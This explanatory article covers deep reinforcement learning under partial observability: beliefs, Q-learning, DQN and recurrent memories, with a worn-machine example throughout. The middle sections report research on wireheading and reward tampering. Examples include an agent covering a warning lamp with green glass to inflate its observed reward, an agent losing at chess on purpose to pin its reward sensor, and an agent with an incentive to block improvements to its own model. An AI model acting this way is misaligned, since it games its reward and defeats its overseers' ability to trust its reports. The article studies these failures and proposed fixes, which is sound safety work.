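# Learning utility functions with deep reinforcement learning when the environment is only partly observed

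## Utility, reward and Q-value when the state is hidden

A utility function assigns each action in each situation a number that represents how good the action is for some decision maker. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program uses numerical rewards to improve its behaviour by trial and error. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program has learned in a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters. Such a network can learn a utility function from rewards, from examples of someone's choices, or from people's comparisons of outcomes.

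All of these routes get harder when someone involved cannot see the full state of the world. Suppose a driver brakes for a child whom the car's camera misses. A learner that has only the camera's pictures may wrongly conclude that the driver dislikes empty roads. Economists have long studied how to infer what people want from their choices under the name dynamic discrete choice, and machine learning researchers call their version inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both, and the definitions below for a fully visible world follow it.

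### When the state is in full view

The standard model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a utility function r(s,a), a probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later payoffs count for less. Reinforcement learning papers usually call r the reward function. The reward signal is the set of numbers the learner receives during training, which can differ from r if a sensor is faulty or an evaluator is careless.

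A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return is the discounted sum of utilities along it: r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) and so on. The Q-value of an action is the expected return from taking it now and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

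The first term on the right depends only on what the decision maker values, while the second also depends on how the world works because it contains the transition probabilities. In chess, for example, the utility is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the end. A move that captures the opponent's queen still has a high Q-value, which comes almost entirely from the rules of chess and the play expected afterwards.

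Someone who knows p can undo the mixture by subtraction:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

The subtraction requires p, but Q-learning, the classic way to estimate Q-values from experience, does not compute p. So training a network to output Q-values does not isolate a utility, even if every output is correct.

### Observations, histories and beliefs

*Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Hidden State* (Hasinoff, 2003) describes an office-cleaning robot that has trouble telling one corner from a similar corner down the hall. This problem is called perceptual aliasing, where several states produce the same observation but may require different actions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models such cases. The state evolves as before, but the agent receives only an observation o, which occurs with probability O(o|s′,a) after action a has led to state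 s′. If the observation always identifies the state, the POMDP reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process.

The agent's history h is everything it has observed and done so far. Its belief b is a probability distribution over the hidden states given that history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(o|s′,a) Σ_s p(s′|s,a) b(s) / P(o|b,a)

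The sum predicts where the action has taken the world. The factor O weights each possibility by how well it accounts for the observation, and the denominator, which is the total probability of that observation, makes the new belief add up to 1. An agent that knows p and O loses nothing by keeping the belief and throwing the history away, as Hasinoff explains, because the belief summarises all that the history reveals about the state. One can therefore treat the POMDP as a Markov decision process whose states are beliefs. The utility of an action in that new process is its expected utility under the belief,

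r_b(b,a) = Σ_s b(s) r(s,a)

and the Q-value becomes

Q(b,a) = r_b(b,a) + γ Σ_o P(o|b,a) max_a′ Q(b′,a′)

where b′ is the belief that results from observing o. Beliefs now enter even the first term. With a visible state, a learner who looked only one step ahead (γ = 0) would have had Q equal to r. With a hidden state it has r averaged over what the agent thinks may be the case.

### A machine that may be worn

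For example, a factory owns a machine that is worn inside with probability 0.4. Nobody can see the wear, but a warning light shows red for 75% of worn machines and 33.3% of good ones, and green otherwise. The operator decides once whether to run the machine or replace it. Running a good machine has utility 1, running a worn one has utility −2, and replacing either has utility 0. Nothing happens afterwards, so each action's Q-value is its expected utility.

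The probability that the machine is worn and the light is red is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3, and the probability that the machine is good and the light is red is 0.6 × 0.333 = 0.2. Red therefore appears half the time, and the belief that the machine is worn after a red light is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. After a green light, the same calculation gives 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. If b is the belief that the machine is worn, running it is worth (1 − b) × 1 + b × (−2) = 1 − 3b.

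| What the operator sees | Belief in wear | Worth of running | Worth of replacing | Better action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red light | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 | Replace |
| Green light | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | Run |
| No light at all | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 | Replace |

Running is the better choice only while the belief in wear is below one third, so it is not enough for the machine to be probably good. Hasinoff lists a common shortcut, which is to act as if the most probable state were the true one. Without the light, the shortcut would run the machine, because good is more likely than worn, and lose 0.2 on average. An operator who runs on green and replaces on red gets an average reward of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, compared with 0 for the best choice without the light.

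If the factory buys better machines, of which only 10% are worn, the Q-value of running under a red light rises from −0.8 to 0.4, even though the light and the utilities are the same. A machine is now worn and shows red with probability 0.075, and is good and shows red with probability 0.3, so the belief in wear after red is only 0.2. A network that had memorised −0.8 would keep replacing machines it should run. Even in the original factory, −0.8 does not determine the utility of running a worn machine, since a belief of 0.45 and a utility of −3 would give the same Q-value.

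### What the utility takes as its input

The function r(s,a) takes the hidden state as an input, but the agent never sees that state, and often the designer does not either. The designer could instead define utility on something the agent does see. In the factory, that could mean assigning 0.4 to running under green, −0.8 to running under red and 0 to replacing. These numbers give the right decisions as long as the light works as designed.

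They stop doing so once the agent can tamper with the light. If the agent can also put a green glass over the lamp before looking, every machine shows green, and every run scores 0.4 in the table of observations, twice the average of 0.2 with an untouched lamp. The agent therefore fits the glass and runs every machine. The factory actually gets −0.2 per machine, which is worse than if it had thrown the lamp away and replaced every machine without checking any of them.

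The general version of this is the delusion box, a function that rewrites the agent's observations before they arrive. The AI theorists Ring and Orseau devised it, and Hibbard (2011) describes it and tries to counter it in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Suppose an agent's utility is the reward it observes, with a maximum of 1, and it gives probability P to the box being real. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most ρP + (1 − P), where ρ < 1 is the average reward the agent would get without using the box if the box exists. Using the box is therefore better whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, a probability of just over two thirds is enough, and exploration can bring P arbitrarily close to 1. Ring and Orseau make related arguments for agents that seek a goal expressed in observations and for agents rewarded for predicting their next observation. Hibbard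 remarks that none of these arguments is a complete proof. Such self-delusion is usually called wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected eating to press a bar that stimulated the reward centre of their brains.

A utility can also take the whole history as its input. The factory agent's history includes the entry "fitted green glass", so a utility on histories can give −0.2 to a run that follows that entry. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) show in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a history-based reward function which avoids the problem always exists, provided that some deterministic policy reliably does the task. Their proof uses a function that gives reward only while the agent has followed that policy exactly. As they point out, anyone who could write such a function could more easily program the policy directly. A useful function on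 histories would have to recognise success however the agent achieved it, and the hard part is working out from the history what the observations still mean.

### Hibbard's two-step definition

That work is exactly what a belief does, and Hibbard proposes to let the agent's own model of the world do it. In the first step the agent infers a model from its history. Among candidate programs q it picks the one with the largest P(h|q) × 2^(−|q|), where |q| is the length of the program, so that a good model accounts for the history and is short. Call the winner q₀. In the second step the agent computes utility on the internal states z of that model, each weighted by its probability given the history:

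u(h) = Σ_z P(z|h,q₀) u_q₀(h,z)

This has the same form as r_b(b,a), but with a learned model instead of the POMDP's known one. It is still a function of the history because, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out, the model itself depends on the entire history. Unlike a utility written directly on histories, it doesn't require anyone to anticipate the green glass. The model includes the fact that a covered lamp shows green whatever state the machine is in. If the agent covers the lamp, green has probability 1 in both states, so the belief in wear stays at 0.4 and the best available action is to replace, with an expected value of 0. Leaving the lamp alone has an expected value of 0.2, so the agent does that.

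Hibbard's own example works the same way but is more complex. The environment has three on-off variables that run through a cycle of seven configurations, except that at each step one of them has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value. The agent's sensors show two of the variables, and the agent can overwrite both readings. Its utility is 1 when a certain action it takes matches "the environment variable that is not observed", and 0 otherwise. During a training period the agent can discover that a third variable must exist, because two on-off variables have only four combinations and cannot account for a cycle of seven, and because the cycle usually resumes in the right place after the agent stops overwriting the sensors. After that, it earns utility by guessing the third variable well. The agent leaves the sensors alone because overwriting them would let the 1% errors accumulate unnoticed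 and make its guesses worse. In a second example, the relevant variable is one that the sensors do show, and an agent that keeps observing it earns 0.875 per step, compared with 0.5 for an agent that overwrites its sensors.

The restraint in these examples comes from the agent's need for information and lasts only as long as that need. Hibbard concedes that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment gains nothing from further observation, so it would have no reason either to protect its sensors or to fool itself. He also acknowledges that he has only two examples and no theorem for a broad class of agents.

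Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, split the state into an inner part, such as the position on a chessboard, and a part that describes what has happened to the agent's sensors. They prove in a short theorem that if the utility depends only on the inner part, tampering with the sensors cannot raise it. They also point out that a utility function on states can depend on the condition of the sensors, because that is part of the state too. For example, a function equal to whatever the reward sensor would read in state s is a valid function of s, and it is at its maximum when the sensor is stuck at 1. In the factory, "the lamp is green" is as much a fact about the world as "the machine is good". Moving the utility from observations to states therefore helps only if the utility depends on the right part of the state. Everitt and Hutter report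 that Hibbard considers his utility functions different in spirit from theirs, but they think a similar argument covers both.

### When the model's variables are not the ones people care about

When an agent has to learn its model, the designer must define the utility before the variables it should refer to exist. This problem does not arise in chess, where the states are known beforehand. Hibbard proposes writing the utility in terms of specifications, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and having the agent search its learned model for something that fits them. If the search finds nothing, or several candidates, the agent fails or has to keep learning. Hibbard considers a model-based utility impossible when the designer knows nothing about the environment, and adds that any other kind would have much the same problem.

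In a later defence of the approach, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) accepts that it needs an accurate model but thinks this requirement is harmless, because an agent with a bad model has simpler ways to fail. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer will die before they can wirehead. This seems to miss part of the difficulty, because a model can be accurate about everything the agent observes and still lack the variable that matters. Everitt and colleagues explain that training a model to predict observations leads it to represent progress on the task only if some possible future observation would reveal that progress. Suppose wear comes in two forms, a slack belt and a cracked guard, and both turn the light red 75% of the time. A model trained to predict the light can merge the two without predicting any worse. If a cracked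 guard injures people, no utility function defined on that model can take that harm into account.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one and finds that its utility function refers to states that the new model doesn't contain. In his example, an agent thinks a corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five. De Blanc translates between the models by assigning to each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. He chooses the translation so that each model, once translated, matches the other's transitions and sensor predictions as closely as possible. In the corridor example, a simple search found a translation that maps the new right-hand end to the old one and divides the new middle position about evenly between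 the two old middle positions, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

He calls the method ad hoc and says that it is not tractable for large models. The method has another limit, which the corridor example does not show because the corridor's ends are unmistakable. Suppose the factory's model gains a third condition, "scuffed", which behaves roughly half like good and half like worn. The translation would then value running a scuffed machine at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5. Whether that value is right depends on what the owner thinks of scuffed machines, and comparing two models of the machine cannot reveal that.

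A reward function can misread a model's beliefs after retraining, even if the content of the model has not changed. Everitt and colleagues note that a reward function which reads a belief as a list of numbers depends on their order. The factory agent might store its belief after a green light as (0.2, 0.8), with wear first. If retraining swaps the two numbers, the old reward function reads the belief in wear as 0.8 and gives running a value of −1.4 instead of the correct 0.4. An agent that takes such a change into account when planning may have a reason to prevent its own model from improving. Everitt and colleagues show that having the agent plan as if it will keep its current model removes this incentive, at least when the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The reward function must still be able to interpret the beliefs it reads.

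### Writing the utility by hand or learning it

An argument that capable agents will have to use learned utilities starts from these difficulties. An agent that plans by simulating many possible futures and choosing the best needs a utility function that returns a sensible number for any simulated future. In a board game, the rules supply this function. For an ambitious goal in the open world, somebody would have to write it as a function of either observations or the agent's internal state.

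If utility is defined on observations, the designer has to know in advance what success will look like through the agent's sensors, objects stop counting when they leave the field of view, and changing the camera can break the utility function. An internal state can keep track of objects out of view, but the designer then has to understand, before the agent exists, how it will represent the world, and further learning may change that representation. The argument's conclusion is that a capable agent will have a utility function u_θ(x), where x is some kind of state and the parameters θ are fitted to examples of states and their worth.

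This is a plausible forecast of engineering practice, but not an impossibility proof. One could also write the utility in human concepts, as Hibbard wants, but one would still have to learn the mapping from the agent's internal state to those concepts.

More data can correct a learned utility, but learning also introduces a weakness. A planner searches for futures with high scores, and some of the highest will go to futures unlike any training example, whose utility u_θ overestimates. On an optimistic view, this weakness usefully limits the agent. If the planner keeps selecting futures because of errors in u_θ, its actions should degenerate into noise, so an agent could never pursue a goal more effectively than its utility model can track it.

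The objection to the optimistic version is that an agent maximising the expected value of a broken utility function is as coherent as one maximising a good one, so it will steadily pursue something nobody intended. The factory agent with the green glass is as methodical as the honest one. AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal (and uncomputable) agent, is a more extreme example. In de Blanc's description, it always tries to maximise the values in its reward channel. Some learned functions may be so jagged that behaviour becomes erratic, but it would be rash to count on that. Even when the utility is learned, an engineer can still put a separate planner around it, though this is somewhat less efficient.

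Another objection is that "the agent learns a utility" is ambiguous. It may mean that a network forecasts the return, that it predicts the reward signal, that a planner uses such a prediction to score possible futures, or only that an outside observer can describe the agent's choices with a utility function. A forecast of the return is a Q-value or something close to it, so it reflects the environment's dynamics as well as the rewards. A prediction of the reward signal will include any flaws in that signal. The observer's utility function may not correspond to any component inside the agent.

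An agent that learns its utility function while acting has some control over the evidence it learns from. Everitt and Hutter show the consequence with a chess-playing agent that is unsure which utility function is correct. It gives probability 2/3 to a function on which losing is worth −1 and 1/3 to one on which losing is worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 on both. Under the agent's current beliefs, losing has an expected utility of −1/3. But the agent can also lose on purpose and fix its reward sensor at 1. Only the second function is compatible with a reward of 1 for a loss, so the agent predicts that it will become certain of that function and values the plan at 1.

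Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to actions for which the probability it assigns to seeing each reward matches the probability implied by its current beliefs about the utility. Under this restriction, the agent cannot expect the evidence to favour a utility function that is easier to satisfy, so it maximises expected utility according to its current beliefs. They tested this in a toy world of 20 states, some with corrupted reward sensors. An ordinary reward maximiser always went to a state where the sensor was stuck at the maximum of 3, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only states with uncorrupted sensors. The theorem and the experiment both cover a single action followed by a single reward, and they leave open the extension to sequences of actions.

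## Training a Q-network on histories

A learner that receives a reward signal can estimate Q-values from it without a hand-written utility function. The usual method is deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to output the Q-value of each action. Its standard form assumes that the network's input identifies the state. If the state is hidden, the input has to be the history or a summary of it, and a summary can leave out information the decision depends on.

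### The algorithm with a visible state

Q-learning holds an estimate of every Q-value and corrects one of them after each step. Suppose an agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The temporal-difference target is

y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′)

and the learner moves its old estimate part of the way towards it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α (y − Q(s,a))

The step size α is between 0 and 1. The target combines one real reward with the learner's own estimate of what comes later. Learning from one's own estimates is called bootstrapping.

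In the factory machine example, nothing happens after the decision, so the target is just the reward. If the estimate for running starts at 0 and α is 0.1, a good machine raises it to 0.1 and a worn one then lowers it to −0.11. No single machine gives the right value, so the learner has to average over many. Rawat and Rust report that a table of Q-values converges to the true ones with probability 1 if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as 1/t. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would break the first condition, so agents often use ε-greedy exploration, taking a random action with a small probability ε. The agent then learns about the best policy while following a different one, which is called off-policy learning.

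A table is impractical when the states are pictures. The deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues trained to play Atari video games, replaces the table with a network Q(s,a;θ) that has adjustable weights θ. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, describe its training, which repeats these steps:

1. The agent acts and stores each experience (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer.
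2. The learner draws experiences from the buffer at random.
3. For each one it computes the target y = r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′;θ⁻), where θ⁻ are the weights of the target network, an older copy of the main network.
4. It adjusts θ to reduce the squared loss (y − Q(s,a;θ))², treating y as a fixed number.
5. Every 10,000 iterations it copies θ into θ⁻.

Consecutive experiences are much alike, so a network trained on them in order would fit the part of the game the agent was in and get worse at the rest. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) also describes a possible feedback loop, in which training on one area leads to moves that keep the agent there and so produce still more data from it. The replay buffer weakens both effects by drawing training examples at random from a long record of experiences. It also lets the learner use each experience several times (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

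The target network stops the target from changing with every adjustment of θ, and it also removes a bias. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, there is no immediate reward, and γ is close to 1. The correct Q-value is about 0.5, but every sampled target differs from it by about that amount, so even a perfect network has a squared loss of about 0.25. If θ also controlled the target, training could reduce this loss by moving the two states' values closer together, even though one state is better. Rawat and Rust give the general formula, in which the squared temporal-difference error equals the squared error in the Bellman equation plus γ² times the variance of the next state's estimated value. With a frozen target, this variance no longer depends on θ.

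### Why training can diverge

Even a network with a single weight w can produce estimates that grow without limit. Suppose its estimates are w for one state and 2w for the next, after which the episode ends. There are no rewards, so the correct weight is 0. With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the first state's target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Training on that state raises w, which raises the second state's estimate by twice as much and so raises the first state's next target. Training on the second state would lower w, because that state's target is 0, but w keeps growing if the buffer holds only experiences from the first state.

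Divergence in this example requires off-policy training, which allows the data to be lopsided; function approximation, which ties the two states' values together; and bootstrapping, which feeds the error back into the target. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad.

A target network alone doesn't stop the estimates in the example from growing. If the copy is frozen at w = 1, the main network settles at w = 1.8, and after the next copy it settles at 3.24. But if the buffer contains the two states equally often, each round multiplies w by 0.36 and the estimates shrink toward 0. So the buffer's contents matter as much as how the learner computes the targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes replay and target networks as ways of limiting the damage, since modern algorithms still contain all three ingredients.

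The proofs of convergence rely on assumptions that rule such cases out. Rawat and Rust report that Melo and colleagues proved convergence for estimates that are weighted sums of fixed features, under a condition on those features and the exploration policy. For deep networks, Rawat and Rust cite a 2023 result by Zhang and colleagues about a version of DQN with replay and a target network. The algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of experiences in the buffer, so halving the error takes four times as many experiences. The proof assumes realizability, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the true Q-function exactly.

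If the correct value depends on a hidden state that is missing from the input, no function of the input can equal it, so making the network larger doesn't help.

### One reading or two

Suppose the factory's warning light gives two readings before the operator decides, and the wear does not change between them. Each reading is as reliable as the single reading was before.

| First reading, second reading | Probability | Belief in wear | Worth of running | Better action |
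| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red, red | 0.292 | 0.771 | −1.31 | Replace |
| Red, green | 0.208 | 0.36 | −0.08 | Replace |
| Green, red | 0.208 | 0.36 | −0.08 | Replace |
| Green, green | 0.292 | 0.086 | 0.74 | Run |

A network whose only input is the second reading must give the same output for both histories that end in green. The squared loss is smallest when that output is the average of the two histories' values, weighted by how often each occurs, which is 0.4. The memoryless learner therefore always runs the machine after green and earns 0.2 per machine, the same as it would without the first reading. An operator who uses both readings earns 0.292 × 0.74, or about 0.217. More data makes the estimate of 0.4 more precise but doesn't close this gap.

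Bootstrapping can spread this error to decisions where the learner isn't missing any information. Suppose that after the first reading the operator can run the machine, replace it or take a second reading for free. If the first reading is green, the second is green with probability 0.583, so reading again is worth 0.583 × 0.743 = 0.433 (ignoring discounting), compared with 0.4 for running at once. If the first reading is red, reading again is worth 0, because the operator will replace the machine whatever the light shows.

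Suppose a learner knows whether it is at the first or second reading but forgets what the first one showed. If it explores by picking actions at random, it values running after a second green at 0.4 and uses that number in its targets. Reading again then seems worth 0.583 × 0.4 = 0.233 after a first green and 0.417 × 0.4 = 0.167 after a first red. These values lead the learner to make the wrong choice in both cases. After a first green it runs at once, and after a first red it reads again and runs if the light has turned green. It earns 0.183 per machine, less than the 0.2 it would earn with only one reading.

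Using the whole history as the state removes the problem. If hao is the history h extended by action a and observation o, then

Q(h,a) = E[r | h,a] + γ Σ_o P(o|h,a) max_a′ Q(hao,a′)

This equation is exact because the history contains everything the agent could use to predict what comes next. It gives the same values as the equation for beliefs, but a learner can estimate them from experience without knowing p or O.

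The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. With two actions and two observations, there are more than a trillion after 20 steps. A learner will almost never meet the same long history twice, let alone infinitely often, so it has to generalise from one history to another. A network also needs an input of manageable size. Practical systems therefore compress the history. Some store only the last few observations and actions. Others use a recurrent network, which updates a memory vector z at every step from its previous contents, the latest action and the latest observation.

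### What Q-learning converges to when the memory is imperfect

One can run Q-learning on the memory's contents, z, as if z were the state. It generally isn't, because histories with different futures can produce the same z. It is then unclear whether the Q-value estimates converge, or what they would mean if they did.

In *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, Kara and Yüksel (2021) answer both questions for a window of recent observations and actions. They assume that the hidden state settles into a single long-run distribution under the exploration policy, the learner tries every action with every possible window infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink with the number of visits. The estimates then converge to the correct Q-values of a slightly different problem, in which the belief just before the window begins always equals the long-run distribution. In effect, the learner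 updates correctly on everything inside the window, but starts from a fixed belief instead of the one the forgotten history would justify.

How much this costs depends on how quickly the starting belief stops mattering. Kara and Yüksel bound the expected loss, compared with the best policy that uses the full history, by

2C/(1 − γ) × Σ_t γᵗ L_t

where C is the largest possible cost of a single step. L_t is a worst-case bound, over policies, on the expected distance between the belief computed from the true starting belief and the one computed from the standard one, after both have taken in the same window. If L_t shrinks as the window gets longer, the problem has what control theorists call filter stability. This tends to happen when the world itself forgets its past quickly or when observations are very informative. Under suitable conditions the bound falls exponentially with the length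 of the window.

In the factory, two operators who begin with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.1 differ by only 0.03 after three green lights in a row. But a single red light initially widens the gap from 0.3 to 0.4, so a short window of observations does not guarantee that their beliefs will move closer together.

Some problems need a very long window. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) discusses a T-shaped maze in which the agent learns at the entrance which way to turn at the far end, then walks down a corridor of 2n identical-looking cells. A window must cover more than 2n steps to be useful at the junction. A policy that cycles through three rules, one per time step, can reach the goal for a corridor of any length without better memory. When the state is visible, changing the rules over time brings no such benefit.

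Sinha and colleagues also prove a more general convergence result, which covers recurrent memories with finitely many possible contents. In the limit, the learner treats the reward for action a with memory z as

r_μ(z,a) = Σ_s ζ_μ(s|z) r(s,a)

where ζ_μ(s|z) is how often the hidden state is s when the memory is z, under the exploration policy μ. A different exploration policy can therefore give different Q-values, even with unlimited data.

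The optional second reading shows why. The value of 0.4 for running the machine after a second green came from a learner that explored at random. Suppose the data came instead from an operator who takes a second reading after every first red but after only one in twenty first greens. Most second greens would then follow a red. Among machines with a second green, the proportion worn would be 0.342 and the average value of running would be −0.026, so a learner trained on these data would replace the machine. Both learners' estimates are correct for their own data. A learner that remembered both readings would get −0.08 after a red then a green, and 0.74 after two greens, from either set of data.

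Sinha and colleagues measured the size of this effect in a small problem with six hidden states, two observations and two actions, where the memory held only the latest observation. Ordinary Q-learning, trained under three exploration policies, learned policies with expected returns of 0, 1.064 and 2.633. The last is the best that any fixed, deterministic rule based on the latest observation can achieve. They then let the learner alternate between two rules, which raised the best possible return to 6.793. One exploration policy led to that return, but the other two led to 1.064 and 0.532, both worse than the simpler learner's best result. They say that how to choose a good exploration policy for these alternating learners is unexplored.

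When the filter is stable, a version of Kara and Yüksel's bound holds for every exploration policy that meets their conditions, and each version shrinks as the window grows. The choice among these policies therefore matters little if the window is long enough.

None of these proofs covers DQN, because they assume a table of Q-values learned under a fixed exploration policy. In DQN the values come from a network, and the ε-greedy policy changes as they change. In the factory example, this can make learning cycle. A learner that values running after a second green at 0.4 will mostly read again after a first red. Its new data then push that value below zero, which removes the reason to read again after red. If it stops, its second readings come only from random exploration, the value climbs back towards 0.4, and the cycle starts again. A later paper, *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based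 Q-learning in POMDPs* (2025), covers variants that add a regularisation term, but still assumes that behaviour during training settles into a limiting pattern.

Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*, bound the loss in terms of how badly the memory predicts the next reward and its own next contents. A designer can try to reduce both errors, and if both are zero, the memory is as good as the full history. Their proof assumes a fixed rule for updating the memory, whereas a recurrent network learns that rule at the same time as the Q-values. They leave a proof for joint learning to future work.

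### The deep recurrent Q-network

A single screen of the video game Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the original DQN took a window of the last four screens as its input. Hausknecht and Stone replaced this window with a learned memory. They substituted a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer for DQN's first fully connected layer, which combines the features extracted by three image-processing layers. An LSTM carries a vector from step to step and learns what to add to it and what to erase. Their deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) receives one screen at a time.

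A recurrent network has to train on sequences, which conflicts with drawing single experiences at random. Hausknecht and Stone tried two solutions. Sequential updates replay a whole episode from its beginning and carry the network's memory forward, but the consecutive experiences are strongly correlated. Random updates start at an arbitrary point in an episode with the memory set to zero and cover only a short stretch. Both performed similarly, so they used random updates for all their reported results, with stretches of ten steps. Training on long stretches was slow at the time, and they estimated that a full training run with ten stacked screens and stretches of 30 steps would take more than 56 days.

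None of the standard games chosen to test the deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) has a hidden state when the network receives four screens as input. Flickering Pong, in which each screen is blank with probability one half, was therefore created for the test. The ordinary network received ten screens at once so that both networks had the same amount of history. DRQN won its games by an average of 12.1 points, while the ordinary network lost by an average of 9.9.

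Pong was an exception. On nine standard games, only two differences were statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. DRQN had no significant wins on flickering versions of the same games.

| Game | DRQN | Ordinary DQN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frostbite | 2875 | 519 |
| Beam Rider | 3269 | 6923 |
| Flickering Pong | 12.1 | −9.9 |
| Flickering Frostbite | 414 | 436 |
| Flickering Beam Rider | 618 | 1686 |

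DRQN's large advantage in Frostbite disappeared when the screen flickered, so the advantage probably had little to do with handling missing information. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that recurrence has no systematic benefit over stacking screens. But when they trained both networks on normal games and tested them with flickering screens, DRQN retained a larger share of its original score at every level of flicker.

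### Stale memories in the replay buffer

Random updates can train the network for a situation that never arises in use. In the two-reading example, suppose a training stretch starts at the second reading. The memory is zero, the light is green, and over many such samples the network learns to output 0.4. In use, its memory at that moment would contain some trace of the first reading, but these samples give it no practice in using that reading. Hausknecht and Stone acknowledge that zeroing the memory makes it harder to learn anything that depends on events before the stretch.

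The learner could instead store the memory vector with each experience and start from that. But the stored vector came from an earlier version of the network. After further training, the network may represent "the first light was red" by different numbers, and the old vector will then give it the wrong information about the history. The same problem affected the reward function that took a belief as a list of numbers, after retraining had swapped their order.

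In 2019 Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues studied this staleness in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* and introduced an agent called R2D2 to reduce it. R2D2 samples a longer stretch of experience, runs the current network over the first part to warm up the memory, and computes the loss only on the remaining steps. In the factory, warming up on the first reading would be enough. In a long corridor, the agent may have seen the entrance sign before the sampled stretch begins, so the network has to rely on the stored vector from which the warm-up starts.

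Kapturowski and colleagues report that R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games, using the same architecture and training parameters for every game. The agent also used distributed training and sampled some experiences more often than others, so the fourfold gain doesn't measure the benefit of the warm-up alone.

R2D2 still trains its memory through the Q-learning loss. Seyedsalehi and colleagues used their bound to design an alternative, in which the memory learns only to predict the next reward and observation, and Q-learning takes the resulting vector as its input. They compared it with a single-machine version of R2D2 on 22 partially observed grid-world tasks, with five training runs each. R2D2 scored zero on seven of the tasks, and the new method scored above zero on six of those. R2D2 did better on 13 of the other 15 tasks, mostly by small margins.

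In the eight tasks for which they plotted both curves, the agent's score began to rise only after the prediction error had fallen. They suggest that a good memory gives the same vector to histories that call for the same behaviour, so what the network learns from one history carries over to the others. The timing fits this explanation, but a correlation does not prove it.

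## Choosing the memory and checking what it keeps

If a network's memory does not keep the first of two warning lights, the Q-values will be wrong however long the network trains. The designer therefore has to choose a memory that keeps the information needed for decisions, and then check that it does.

### What each memory stores

An explicit belief filter stores the belief and updates it by Bayes' rule. In the factory it needs only one number, the log-odds of wear, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of wear to the probability of no wear. This starts at log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. Each red light adds log(0.75/0.333) = 0.81, and each green light adds log(0.25/0.667) = −0.98. After red then green the total is −0.58, which corresponds to the belief of 0.36 calculated earlier.

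The filter requires a model of how the world works, and the computation it needs grows with the number of states. A machine with 20 parts, each good or worn, has more than a million states. Lambrechts notes in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that computing the belief is generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous. A common approximation is a particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of sampled states. Either filter fails if its model is wrong, for example if nobody updates the starting probability after the factory buys better machines.

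Stacking frames is much simpler because there is no memory to train. The computation required is proportional to the number of frames, but the network loses any information older than the oldest frame in the stack.

The LSTM in the recurrent Q-network of 2015 is a gated recurrent network. In a simpler kind, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), each component of the memory z follows

z_t = (1 − g_t) z_{t−1} + g_t c_t

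where c_t is proposed new content and g_t is a gate between 0 and 1. The network computes both from the current input and the old memory. A gate that stays at 0.01 for 100 steps leaves about 37% of the original content. Storage never grows, but everything has to fit into one vector, and the computer has to work through a training sequence one step at a time. The training signal also has to travel back through every step. If each step multiplies it by 0.95, less than 1% is left after 100 steps, and if each step multiplies it by 1.05, it grows more than a hundredfold. Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, try to avoid both problems with a unitary network, in which the recurrent matrix preserves the length of the memory vector.

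Linear state-space models drop the gate. The linear recurrent unit (LRU) updates its memory by

z_t = Λ z_{t−1} + B o_t

where B is a matrix and Λ multiplies each component by its own fixed number λ, with magnitude below 1. A component with λ = 0.99 also keeps 37% after 100 steps, but it decays at that rate whatever the agent observes. Because the update is linear, a computer can process many steps of a training sequence in parallel. The factory's log-odds total is a recurrence of this kind with λ = 1.

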